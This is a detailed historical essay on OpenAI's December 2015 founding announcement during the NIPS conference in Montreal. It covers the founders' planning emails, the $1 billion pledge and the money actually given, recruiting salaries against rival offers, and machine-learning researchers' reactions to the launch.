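# The founding announcement of OpenAI during the NIPS 2015 conference and how researchers received it

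## How OpenAI was planned and what it announced

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research group. Its founders announced it on Friday 11 December 2015 in a short online post, "Introducing OpenAI". That week much of the machine-learning field was in Montreal for its main academic conference.

Four people led the founding of OpenAI. Sam Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in very young companies. Elon Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever was a research scientist at Google and a leading figure in deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks.

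Much of what is now public about their planning comes from emails released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. PBS reported that a judge dismissed the suit in 2026 because it was filed too late. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the messages in order. Each side released emails to help its case, and some passages are redacted. The emails are good evidence of what the founders wrote on a given day, but much weaker evidence of what they said in conversation.

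### The conference and the companies

Researchers in machine learning (building programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) present much of their best work at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS. In 2015 it ran from 7 to 12 December and drew almost 4,000 people. According to a review for the IEEE Signal Processing Society, attendance was a record, and of 1,838 submitted papers the conference accepted 403, a disproportionate number of them in deep learning.

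Companies had become a large part of this academic world. Google had two deep-learning groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Facebook had also built a laboratory. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, observed that much AI research took place inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, or at universities with close commercial ties. The companies often published their research, but commercial interests guided it.

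Musk later went further, testifying in April 2026 that Google at that time had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Author affiliations at the conference suggest that Google led in talent but was far from having a monopoly. Google was the most common affiliation, with 69 entries in Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2015 Venue Overview*, compared with 53 for MIT and 45 for Stanford.

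### From a May email to a December post

The earliest written proposal in the released emails is Altman's. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would earn something like start-up pay if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

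A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The group would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. It would try to build general AI before anyone else and then use it for "individual empowerment". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Neither the five-person board nor the Mountain View building appears in the December announcement.

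Brockman wrote on his blog that he had dinner with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a handful of others in August 2015. Everyone brought ideas, he recalled, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. At the 2026 trial he added that the dinner was in Menlo Park, that Musk arrived an hour late and that Altman drove him home (Lopatto, 2026). Brockman had left Stripe by then and took on the organising full-time. He and Altman began to gather a team, and by November he was drafting the public post and sending offer letters.

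Musk gives a different account of the origin. He testified that the company grew out of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he also claimed credit for the idea, the name and the recruitment of the key people. The emails neither confirm nor refute most of this. Altman wrote first, but Musk may well have had the same idea earlier. Brockman was still asking Musk for name suggestions on 22 November, and Musk's draft of 8 December includes "OpenAI", which is consistent with his claim to the name.

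On 20 November, Altman proposed setting up "YC AI" as a Delaware non-profit. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board, two outsiders would join later, and the board would vote before any dangerous technology was released. Musk wanted the group to be independent of YC, with YC only as a supporter. He also objected that paying people partly in YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", and thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

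In a December post, OpenAI (2024) cited this exchange as evidence that Musk had questioned the non-profit from the start. He had, but his alternative kept a non-profit alongside the company, and within three weeks he was drafting an opening paragraph that began by calling OpenAI a non-profit. He won the argument about YC, whose research arm appears in the founding announcement as one of nine donors.

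Brockman and Musk also disagreed about the post's audience. Brockman wanted it to appeal to researchers, or at least to those the group hoped to hire, and to present OpenAI as a neutral newcomer looking to collaborate. Musk wanted a version for the general public, with a longer recruiting document linked at the end. By 8 December, Musk was stressing recruitment too: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

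At 12:35 pm on the 11th, Altman told Musk that the news would be out at 1:30 pm Pacific time, which was 4:30 pm in Montreal. Higginbotham's story for Fortune is timestamped 6:24 pm Eastern, so the post was up within two hours of the planned time.

### Online, during the conference

OpenAI's founders made their announcement on the web, and there is no sign that anyone made it from the stage at NIPS. In the official NIPS (2015) calendar, the main conference sessions end on Thursday 10 December, and Friday and Saturday are for workshops. The NIPS (2015) programme overview lists 38 workshops, which were meant as informal discussions. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* came from a reporter who had spent the week in Montreal. He wrote that the announcement "coincides" with the meeting and described a symposium on the ethics of AI, but no statement by OpenAI. Somebody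 may still have spoken about it in a workshop on the afternoon of the announcement.

The released emails from 2015 don't include a reason for choosing that Friday. But the timing fits the purpose Musk had described, since the people OpenAI most wanted to hire were in one building and some were already considering rival offers.

### What the founders promised and what they hoped

Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the full announcement the day it was made for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The announcement is short, and its argument runs roughly as follows. Deep learning had produced surprising results in recognising images, translating text and transcribing speech. AI systems were still narrow, but people would keep removing their limits, and in the extreme case the systems would match humans on "virtually every intellectual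 task". Human-level AI could do enormous good or damage, and nobody could tell when it might arrive. So when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

The post barely explains how a new laboratory would become a leading one, or how its existence would prevent the damage. Its one sentence linking legal form to good conduct says that, without financial obligations, the researchers could "better focus on a positive human impact". The post names no rival company and omits the reason Altman had put first in May, which was developing advanced AI before Google did.

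The post named nine staff. Sutskever was research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The other founding members were Andrej Karpathy, Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Vicki Cheung, Durk Kingma, Trevor Blackwell and Pamela Vagata. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The advisers were Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine and Vishal Sikka. Bengio was among the best-known academics in deep learning, and Sikka was chief executive of Infosys, an Indian technology company that was also a donor.

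The commitments are fewer and looser than the name "OpenAI" suggests:

- **Publishing.** Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, as papers, blog posts or code. This is a policy of encouragement. It obliges no one to publish anything.
- **Patents.** OpenAI's patents, "if any", would be "shared with the world". This is the firmest promise in the post, though the founders gave no licence terms.
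- **Collaboration.** OpenAI would "freely collaborate" with people at many institutions, and it expected to work with companies to "research and deploy new technologies". A reader in 2015 could therefore have foreseen commercial partners.

The founders were "hoping" OpenAI would become a leading institution, and their "aim" was to build value for everyone. They did not promise to release data or trained systems, and the phrase "open source" does not appear in the post. Some readers thought they had promised more. Higginbotham wrote in Fortune that any advances would be publicly available.

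The phrase "open source" does appear in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of December 2015, which far fewer people read at the time. Under the certificate, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a court filing, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This goes further than the post because it concerns the technology itself and is in a legal document, but "seek to" and "when applicable" weaken it considerably. The certificate also barred organising the corporation for anyone's private gain, according to a court order of January 2026 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

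### The sentence about distributing AI

The announcement's sentence about who should have AI changed wording at least three times. Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening on the morning of 8 December, and Altman sent back a revision about an hour later.

| Version | How widely to spread AI | What else the passage had |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December 2015 | "as broadly as possible" | Power should not be "overly concentrated" |
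| Altman's draft, 8 December 2015 | "as broadly as possible" | AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" |
| Published text, 11 December 2015 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | No mention of concentration |
| OpenAI's page, copy stored in June 2026 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | No mention of concentration |

Neither draft has a safety condition. Someone added "safely" in the last three days, but the emails do not show who. With that word, the founders committed to spreading AI only as far as they could without danger. It was the post's only explicit reference to safety, apart from the remark about AI "built or used incorrectly".

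The word "safely" no longer appears in the announcement on OpenAI's own site. That page, OpenAI (2015), is still dated 11 December 2015 and is otherwise almost identical to Conn's reprint. The original included the word, since MIT Technology Review and Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* both quoted it, and Future Timeline (2015) was still quoting it on 16 December. One early account, the Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated the day of the launch, has "distributed as possible" instead. But it joins two separate sentences with an ellipsis, so its writer may have trimmed the quotation.

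The change could therefore have been made at any point in a window of more than ten years, and there is no public explanation of it. Someone did revise the page after publication, because the Twitter handle is different and the contact email address is gone. It is impossible to tell from the text alone whether the editor was smoothing an awkward phrase or removing a condition. By June 2016, OpenAI was using similar wording elsewhere, describing its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that its benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2016). That resembles the later wording of the announcement, but it refers to the benefits of AI rather than AI itself, and it keeps the word "safe".

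A better-known deletion was made in OpenAI's tax filings, not in the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in those filings when the company restructured. The date of that deletion does not show when the announcement was edited.

The opening of both 8 December drafts also warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version still says the outcome is uncertain, but it replaces the warning about pay with "the work is difficult". The emails do not explain this change either.

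### The billion dollars

Musk proposed the $1 billion figure that made headlines. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, according to a March post by OpenAI (2024). On 22 November 2015, Musk wrote to Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment. He added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

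The $1 billion figure was meant to impress, and one very rich man had privately guaranteed it, but the public was told neither of these things. The post listed as funders six people (Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the YC partner Jessica Livingston and the investor Peter Thiel) and three organisations (Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research). The founders wrote that these funders "have committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. They gave no breakdown by donor and no payment schedule. Higginbotham nonetheless described the $1 billion as "donated".

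OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to its 2025 court filing, or some 13 per cent of the sum announced. Musk gave about $38 million of this. According to the January 2026 order, $12.7 million of his money was for office rent and the rest came mainly in quarterly gifts of $5 million. He had given a little over $28 million when he left the board in February 2018, though people often quote the full $38 million as his total at that point. The remainder, just under $10 million, was rent paid up to September 2020. In a 2023 social media post, Musk had said he contributed $100 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he said under oath, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million". He also conceded that he had spoken of committing "up to a billion dollars" (*I did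 say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026), and explained that he had lost faith in the other founders.

The shortfall does not by itself make the announcement false. OpenAI had warned that it would spend little of the money at first, and donors had committed the money without yet handing it over. But OpenAI never had a billion-dollar fund to draw on, and the guarantee failed when the laboratory needed it. Musk suspended his quarterly gifts in 2017. Altman testified in 2026 that this left the group "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Hoffman then covered salaries and operations. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under half.

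Some of the money also came from donors who were not on the founding list. YC Research never gave anything, according to TechStory's summary of the tax filings, while Altman lent $3.75 million and then forgave the loan. Altman testified that the major donors included Hoffman's foundation and Amazon Web Services, both on the 2015 list. He also named the video-game executive Gabe Newell, Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures and the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research, none of which the announcement had mentioned.

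## Hiring and counteroffers at the conference

### Ten invitations

Brockman came from software and was new to AI research, so he began by asking people in the field whom to hire. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, drew up a list of the best researchers. Over several weeks, Brockman contacted as many of them as he could, along with several people not on the list.

Many liked the idea but were wary of leaving good positions for a laboratory that did not yet exist, so Brockman invited the ten he wanted most to spend a Saturday at a winery in Napa Valley. Zaremba, who was finishing a doctorate at New York University, met Altman, Sutskever, Schulman and Karpathy there, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). Brockman later said the drive had helped because the passengers could do nothing but talk. He may have meant the same trip when he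 described the group sitting in traffic for an hour and a half without noticing, which he did at the 2026 trial, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

At the end of the day, Brockman asked all ten to join and gave them three weeks to decide. By his account nine accepted, but the announcement listed only nine staff including Brockman, so at most eight of them can have come from his ten invitations. One person may have accepted and then dropped out or started later, or Brockman may have counted himself. The acceptances were also less firm than they appear in his account, because the most important recruit was still undecided on the day of the launch.

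### Sutskever's answer

Brockman testified in 2026 that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", Local News Matters reported. One of Sutskever's worries was Musk. He texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, that the work could become "very stressful", and that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be paying for everything.

At 11:30 on the morning of 11 December, Pacific time, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was going to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS". Musk first asked whether Sutskever had come back with "a solid yes", and offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. At 12:15, 75 minutes before the post was due online, Altman replied that Sutskever had "just" given his word.

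Musk and Brockman both claim credit for recruiting Sutskever. In a November 2023 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), Musk described a contest with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other". Musk also testified that Larry Page never spoke to him again after Sutskever's move, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Brockman testified that he had handled the difficult part himself, pressing Sutskever as the deadline approached and getting his yes in a last-minute text message. The emails fit Brockman's timing. Musk was asking Altman for news that Friday, so he evidently did not get the final answer himself, though he may have done much of the persuading before then.

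Altman's report about DeepMind was second-hand, from an informant he did not name, and no released email confirms that DeepMind made the offers he expected on Saturday. But other companies were certainly bidding, and some of the late offers reached recruits at the conference. Zaremba said he was offered two or three times his market value, and told Wired in 2016 that the amount was "borderline crazy", a remark also quoted in *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company*. The largest offer to him on record came from Facebook.

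The released emails give little support to the story, in circulation since spring 2016, that these late offers forced Musk and Altman to delay the announcement. Altman expected DeepMind's offers on Saturday and the post went up on Friday, so the threat was, if anything, a reason to hurry. No released email mentions an earlier launch date. The founders may have held the post back for a few hours to wait for Sutskever. Offers made earlier in the week could also have delayed it by a day or two, but *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has no messages from 9 or 10 December that would settle the question.

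### The parties

NIPS was a good place to look for staff. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) pointed out that attendees far outnumbered accepted papers, so most had come to learn and socialise. Neil Lawrence, the conference's general chair, wrote in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that OpenAI, Google and Facebook had hosted parties with open bars, hoping to attract "the latest and brightest minds".

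Lawrence did not give a date or place for OpenAI's party. A blog post titled *OpenAI* mentions "a small event" that the company held near the conference venue on Saturday 12 December, which may be the same occasion. The post is a weak source, since it misspells Brockman's name and puts the announcement on the last day of the conference instead of the day before. The date is still plausible, because OpenAI could hardly have thrown a party under its own name before the announcement on Friday afternoon, and the conference ended on Saturday. Lawrence was well placed to know that OpenAI had entertained researchers in Montreal, but the party could have been on either Friday or Saturday evening, with Saturday more likely.

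### What OpenAI paid

The template offer letter that Brockman sent Musk on 22 November listed a salary of $175,000. Under a separate letter, the researcher would also receive 0.25 per cent of each YC "batch" (the group of start-ups that YC funds at one time) for which they were present, formally as payment for advising YC. Musk preferred a cash bonus that staff could convert into stock in YC or SpaceX. In an email that month, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he wrote that he could do "pretty much" what he wanted at SpaceX because it was private.

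On the 11th, Altman warned Musk about DeepMind and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI added $100,000 the next day, which raised the founding salary by 57 per cent to $275,000 within a day of the launch. In return, the founders asked each recruit for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers".

Brockman admitted that the stock was "hard to value exactly". In an email to Musk of 21 February 2016, he equated a $125,000 bonus with 0.12 per cent of YC. He assumed that staff could not sell the stock for eight years, and he discounted its eventual value by 20 per cent for each year of waiting. Eight such discounts leave about 17 per cent, so stock that he counted as $125,000 would eventually have to be worth about $745,000, which he rounded to $750,000. On the same formula, the founding team's 0.25 per cent would have been worth about $260,000 at the time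 and a little over $1.5 million eight years later, if both percentages refer to the same kind of stake. Founding members could also swap the stock permanently for an annual bonus of $125,000, which would have brought their cash pay to $400,000.

### What the rivals offered

Brockman's February email also listed what other companies were paying or offering, but it did not include the largest known figure. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Google offered Sutskever $6 million a year and he turned it down. The sum emerged at the trial in May 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026) adds that the job was at DeepMind. The email does mention "the numbers they threw at Ilya", which supports the claim that Google bid heavily.

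| Researcher | Company | Pay per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 plus YC stock | Written offer of $175,000, then a raise |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total | Offer; unclear whether in writing |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | About $1.25 million | Verbal offer, with no letter |
| Ilya Sutskever | Google | $6 million | Offer; unclear whether in writing |
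| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 cash plus $600,000 in stock | Existing pay |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock | Existing pay |

Only OpenAI's own offer is known to have been in writing. Brockman passed on the other figures while asking Musk whether OpenAI should pay more, so he had some reason to choose striking ones. He said Apple, which he called "a bit desperate", was offering $550,000 in cash, but he didn't think anyone good was accepting.

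The amount of money researchers gave up to join OpenAI varied widely. Schulman thought he could easily have gotten DeepMind to raise its offer to $300,000, but OpenAI's salary after the raise was already $25,000 above the offer he had. Zaremba turned down a verbal offer about four and a half times as large as the founding salary. The amount Sutskever gave up can't be calculated from the email, because Brockman listed Sutskever, Blackwell and himself as "special cases" without giving their terms.

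### Why the researchers came

The recruits said that money was not the deciding factor. Zaremba recalled that the enormous offers put him off because he felt the companies were trying to stop OpenAI at least as much as to hire him. Sutskever said that Google had made it "very compelling" to stay, but that he left because of the strength of the group and, "to a very large extent", its mission. Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, told Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, that he had joined "mainly because I heard about who else is on the team". He also enjoyed the freedom to publish, since he had got into trouble for sharing too much while working inside companies.

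All three were speaking as OpenAI staff while the laboratory was trying to hire more people. Sutskever had privately told the other founders that openness was useful for recruitment, so praising it in interviews was partly advertising. But the sums make their story more credible, because pay alone does not easily explain why Zaremba would pass up $1.25 million a year for a salary of $175,000 or $275,000, even with the YC stock.

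Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was competing for the same people, was less impressed. He said in 2016 that OpenAI's staff "are paid as if they are working in the industry", which was true of Schulman. The founders relied on pay as well as idealism. Altman proposed a six-figure raise in a message to Musk, in which he also said he thought the staff were "all motivated by the mission here".

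Pay mattered to some later candidates. Tulloch was close to accepting in February 2016 but worried about "such a large paycut". Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an intern over money. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, while Facebook offered the same plus free housing and Google offered about $11,000.

The famous backers' effect on recruiting is harder to judge. Altman had expected them to help, and in June 2015 he told Musk that even his public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting". Musk's money also made the salaries possible. But Sutskever saw Musk's involvement as a reason to hesitate, and when he, Zaremba and Karpathy explained their decisions, none of them named the backers.

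Most of the team had already accepted salaries of $175,000 when OpenAI, after the launch, offered another $100,000 and asked them to ignore other offers, so the raise served mainly to keep people rather than recruit them. The prospect of working with one another probably did more to bring them in. Brockman had been unable to get many researchers to commit one at a time, but he succeeded after he brought ten of them together and let them see who else might join.

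### Hiring after the launch

At 4:41 pm on launch day, Musk wrote to the new team that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned", and asked them to think hard about who should join next. He recommended people who had not finished a graduate or even an undergraduate degree but were "obviously brilliant". "Better to have them join before they achieve a breakthrough", he wrote. He didn't say why, but such people would have been cheaper and easier to hire. The advice suited a team that already included Karpathy and Zaremba, who had not yet finished their doctorates.

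OpenAI soon tried to hire established researchers too. Its standard offer in February 2016 was $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus, which new staff could take as stock. The bonus depended on performance and could fall to zero. Brockman made an exception for Goodfellow, whom he considered the best person at Google Brain, and planned to offer him the founding team's terms, a $275,000 salary plus YC stock. Google was paying Goodfellow $765,000 a year in cash and stock. Goodfellow had said that money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could afford a house in the San Francisco Bay Area.

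Brockman asked Musk whether OpenAI should keep its offer unchanged if Google raised its bid. Musk answered, "Let's go higher", and warned that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". That month Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had planned, partly because of "the salaries in the field". According to The Verge, Musk agreed to contribute $20 million a year for three years, with Altman adding $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. Goodfellow joined that spring, but the released emails do not show what OpenAI agreed to pay him.

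## How machine-learning researchers responded

There is no known survey of NIPS attendees, so the evidence for what researchers thought of OpenAI is a small set of blog posts, interviews and forum threads. Some of the writers worked for rival companies, and at least one hoped for OpenAI's help. Their remarks show which arguments people made, but not how many agreed with each.

The announcement drew 1,107 points and 376 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers that YC runs, according to *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025). The day's next most popular item, with 344 points, was also about OpenAI. But most of the site's readers were not machine-learning researchers, and they were likely to notice any project led by YC's president.

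Specialists wrote less about the announcement. On 13 December Igor Carron, who ran the research blog Nuit Blanche, listed the reactions he had noticed. Besides OpenAI's own post, he linked to three pieces with "OpenAI" in the title, by Sébastien Bubeck, Ben Goertzel and David J. Klein. Klein's was called "OpenAI: Some thoughts, mostly questions".

### The welcome

The best report of the general mood comes from Lawrence, the conference's chair. On 14 December he wrote in The Guardian that OpenAI's plan to publish code and papers was "admirable" and that "the wider community is already excited by what the company could achieve". This was one man's impression three days after the announcement, but he had just spent a week among the people he was describing.

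Krakovna, who attended the conference, wrote on 27 December that it was exciting to see OpenAI launched. She thought open-sourcing its research was clearly good in the short and medium term, but she had concerns about the long run, when AI approached human level.

Goertzel was the most enthusiastic. In 2008 he had co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. In *OpenAI — quick thoughts* he marvelled at "a BILLION freakin' dollars, for open-source AI". He expected the laboratory to produce free computer-vision tools as good as the commercial ones. He also thought small academic and volunteer projects could now grow with OpenAI's money and staff instead of selling to Google or Facebook, so their founders could keep working and publishing freely.

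Goertzel hoped that OpenCog would be one of those projects, so he had a stake in the laboratory he was praising. He also assumed that OpenAI's work would be open source, which the announcement had not promised.

John Langford, who was about to chair ICML, another of the field's large conferences, had a less clear view. In a short blog post after NIPS, he asked what OpenAI would do better than the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government agency that funds much university research and has a "similar(ish)" goal. The question could be read as a complaint, though he followed it with "I can think of many possibilities" and did not list them. He also incorrectly called the pledge an endowment.

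Karpathy answered a similar question when Fan interviewed him that month. He thought researchers worked better in one room than in a network spread across institutions, where people have slightly different incentives and goals. The NSF mostly funds work spread across institutions, so OpenAI differed from it in this respect.

He also thought that being a non-profit brought unexpected help. Dozens of places had written to offer services, collaboration or time on their graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. He said this would be "unthinkable" at a company. In *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*, The Next Web had wondered whether OpenAI could get people on other AI projects to help, and Karpathy's answer suggests that some were willing. But he named none of them, and offering help in the first week required little commitment.

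### Recipes without ingredients

Lawrence welcomed OpenAI but also raised the most developed objection of that month. He thought sharing algorithms would do less good than people supposed, because of how machine learning works.

A program of hand-written rules is a complete system, but a machine-learning algorithm can make useful decisions only after a computer has combined it with data. Lawrence compared the algorithm to a recipe, the data to eggs and flour, and large computing centres to ovens. Someone with only the recipe can't make the cake, and poor ingredients make a bad one.

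He then used the comparison to explain why Google and Facebook had already released some of their code. The ideas behind the recent advances had come from universities, he argued, and a shortage of data and computing power had held them back. Because the companies' real value lay in "the vast quantities of data they retain about each one of us", they could give away recipes. If so, one more laboratory publishing algorithms would do little to weaken them.

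This left OpenAI with two problems. It needed enough data for its own research, and Lawrence called its access to such data an open question. It also needed a way for everyone else to get good data, or the benefits of its published work would go mainly to those who already had data. He thought a system for sharing data might be much harder to build than one for sharing algorithms.

An essay in the *Harvard Business Review* (2015) reached a similar conclusion within days. Its writer, who claimed no expertise in AI, guessed that the organisations with the most computing power and private data would be best able to exploit whatever OpenAI shared. These were the same large companies that worried OpenAI's founders.

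Karpathy, one of the founders, had a partial answer. He told Fan that OpenAI might at some point use data from Musk's or YC's companies, but that it could go "quite far" with public datasets and ones it made itself. He also disputed how much the companies were sharing. Google's TensorFlow and the Torch library that Facebook used were research tools, he said, and "tiny specks" of what the companies had, not results that others could build on. So he agreed with Lawrence that the released code was worth less than it seemed, but he thought the companies were holding back findings as well as the data that concerned Lawrence. A laboratory that published its own findings could help make up for the missing ones.

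Reddit users questioned the team about access to data in a January 2016 question-and-answer session, a selection of which Futurism reprinted. One user asked whether OpenAI would compile open datasets, since private data gave Google and Facebook an advantage. Zaremba replied that the team would build a dataset if it found one that would advance research, but that good research was often possible with existing data. He said data mattered more immediately to a company that needed a strong result than to a researcher looking for a better model. Another user asked how research could stay open if it relied on a company's private data. Zaremba said OpenAI would try to persuade the company to release an anonymised version, or use as little of the data as possible.

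These are reasonable answers to the question of how OpenAI would do its own research, but they don't address Lawrence's other problem, which was how people without data would benefit from it. In the same session, Karpathy gave Lawrence some support. Asked what he would do with a graphics processor from the year 2100, he said he would get results faster but would still be held up by a lack of suitable data and of ideas about what to run. He said most people saw computing power as the main bottleneck, but data "is just as critical".

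By April 2016 Brockman had a more ambitious reply. Most deep learning then depended on examples that people had labelled by hand, such as photographs marked "cat". He said that if machines could learn well without labels, they could learn from "all this knowledge on the Internet". That would make private collections of data much less important.

Brockman has turned out to be closer to right about data, and Lawrence about computing. OpenAI trained its later language models largely on text from the public internet and did not need Facebook's user records to build them. Companies also began to give away more data than Lawrence had expected. In a 2016 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark of OpenAI listed new releases that included a large set of videos from Google and a set of texts from Salesforce.

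Lawrence had compared data to coal, but Clark pointed out that turning coal into energy takes expensive infrastructure. He quoted Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, who calculated that £20,000 would buy three machines for AI research, while typical company experiments used hundreds or thousands. Anyone could read a published method or download a public dataset, but few could afford to use them on that scale.

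### Whether deep learning was the right bet

Nearly all of OpenAI's first researchers specialised in deep learning, which was less dominant in the field than the press coverage implied. Bubeck opened his post, *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI* (2015), by observing that deep learning did not account for all of the conference's growth. Only about 40 of the 403 papers, or 10 per cent, were on the subject. The post attracted 18 comments.

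Hongyu Su, who published his notes on the conference, doubted that deep learning could lead to general AI. He thought it was more engineering than science. That suited Google and Facebook, which could spend money and talent on it to make more money, but he believed engineering alone could not solve a problem as complicated as general AI. He called deep learning "very premature" as the main method for such a project. He still welcomed the funding, writing that "throwing money to research is always a good sign".

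Su also reported that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the group would rely mostly on experiments because practical results in neural networks were far ahead of theory. Su saw this as part of the problem. The researcher added that the group would not restrict itself to deep learning.

The reporter MIT Technology Review sent to Montreal shared some of this doubt, writing that deep learning had done amazing things for image and speech recognition but that even a toddler's level of intelligence would probably take much more. The same doubt was behind Geometric Intelligence, a second company launched at NIPS. According to Krakovna, it was led by Gary Marcus and Zoubin Ghahramani and was developing an alternative to deep learning that could learn from less data. Marcus wanted to borrow more from how human minds acquire knowledge. Goertzel also noticed the bias towards deep learning among OpenAI's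 advisers, but he expected the leaders to change direction if another approach produced exciting results.

Sutskever largely confirmed this in the January session on Reddit. He said OpenAI focused on deep learning because it was the most promising area at the time and because a small team needed people with similar backgrounds. It would spend time on a new technique that looked likely to produce significant results. Karpathy was closer to the sceptics, telling Fan that researchers might be missing "differences of a 'kind'" and that improving current systems would not be enough to reach superintelligence. But he saw no fundamental barrier to human-level AI and expected good progress over several decades.

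Langford made the case for learning systems in general in *Learning to avoid not making an AI*, a later blog post that was not about OpenAI. He first estimated how much computing a human-level AI could need. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that operate up to about 100 times a second, which gives an upper limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second. Existing systems could reach that, so he concluded that the obstacle was software.

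He then compared writing software that imitates intelligent behaviour directly with writing software that learns the behaviour from simpler beginnings. He argued that the first approach often works better early on, but that a system that has learned one thing can go on to learn others. Learning had already proved better in vision and speech, while neither approach had yet prevailed in games, driving and chatbots. His argument supports OpenAI's general direction, though it does not single out deep learning.

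LeCun answered the complaint about engineering in *Yann Response*, a 2017 reply to a critic who had compared the field's methods to alchemy. He wrote that useful devices usually come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He argued that expecting theory to come first had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked.

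OpenAI's record is now the strongest evidence against Su's view. *Ten years*, OpenAI's retrospective on its first decade, describes an AI that outperforms most of the smartest people in the hardest intellectual competitions. That system is a deep neural network. Su could fairly reply that "premature" was a judgement about 2015, and that researchers had to invent a good deal in between. But the method he thought unsuitable was the one that worked, and OpenAI succeeded largely through the experimental approach that had bothered him.

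### Competing objectives and patents

Two well-known doubts about OpenAI's motives date from April 2016, more than four months after the launch. By then the team was about to release its first software, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

LeCun saw "some competing objectives" at OpenAI, which he said was a non-profit but had "a very close link with Y Combinator". YC owned shares in many young companies that could profit from better AI, and Musk's companies needed AI as well. Brockman replied that OpenAI would give these companies no special treatment, because it was a research outfit and not a consulting firm. In January he had allowed that OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company if an important collaboration required it, but only very rarely and for an exceptional benefit to others.

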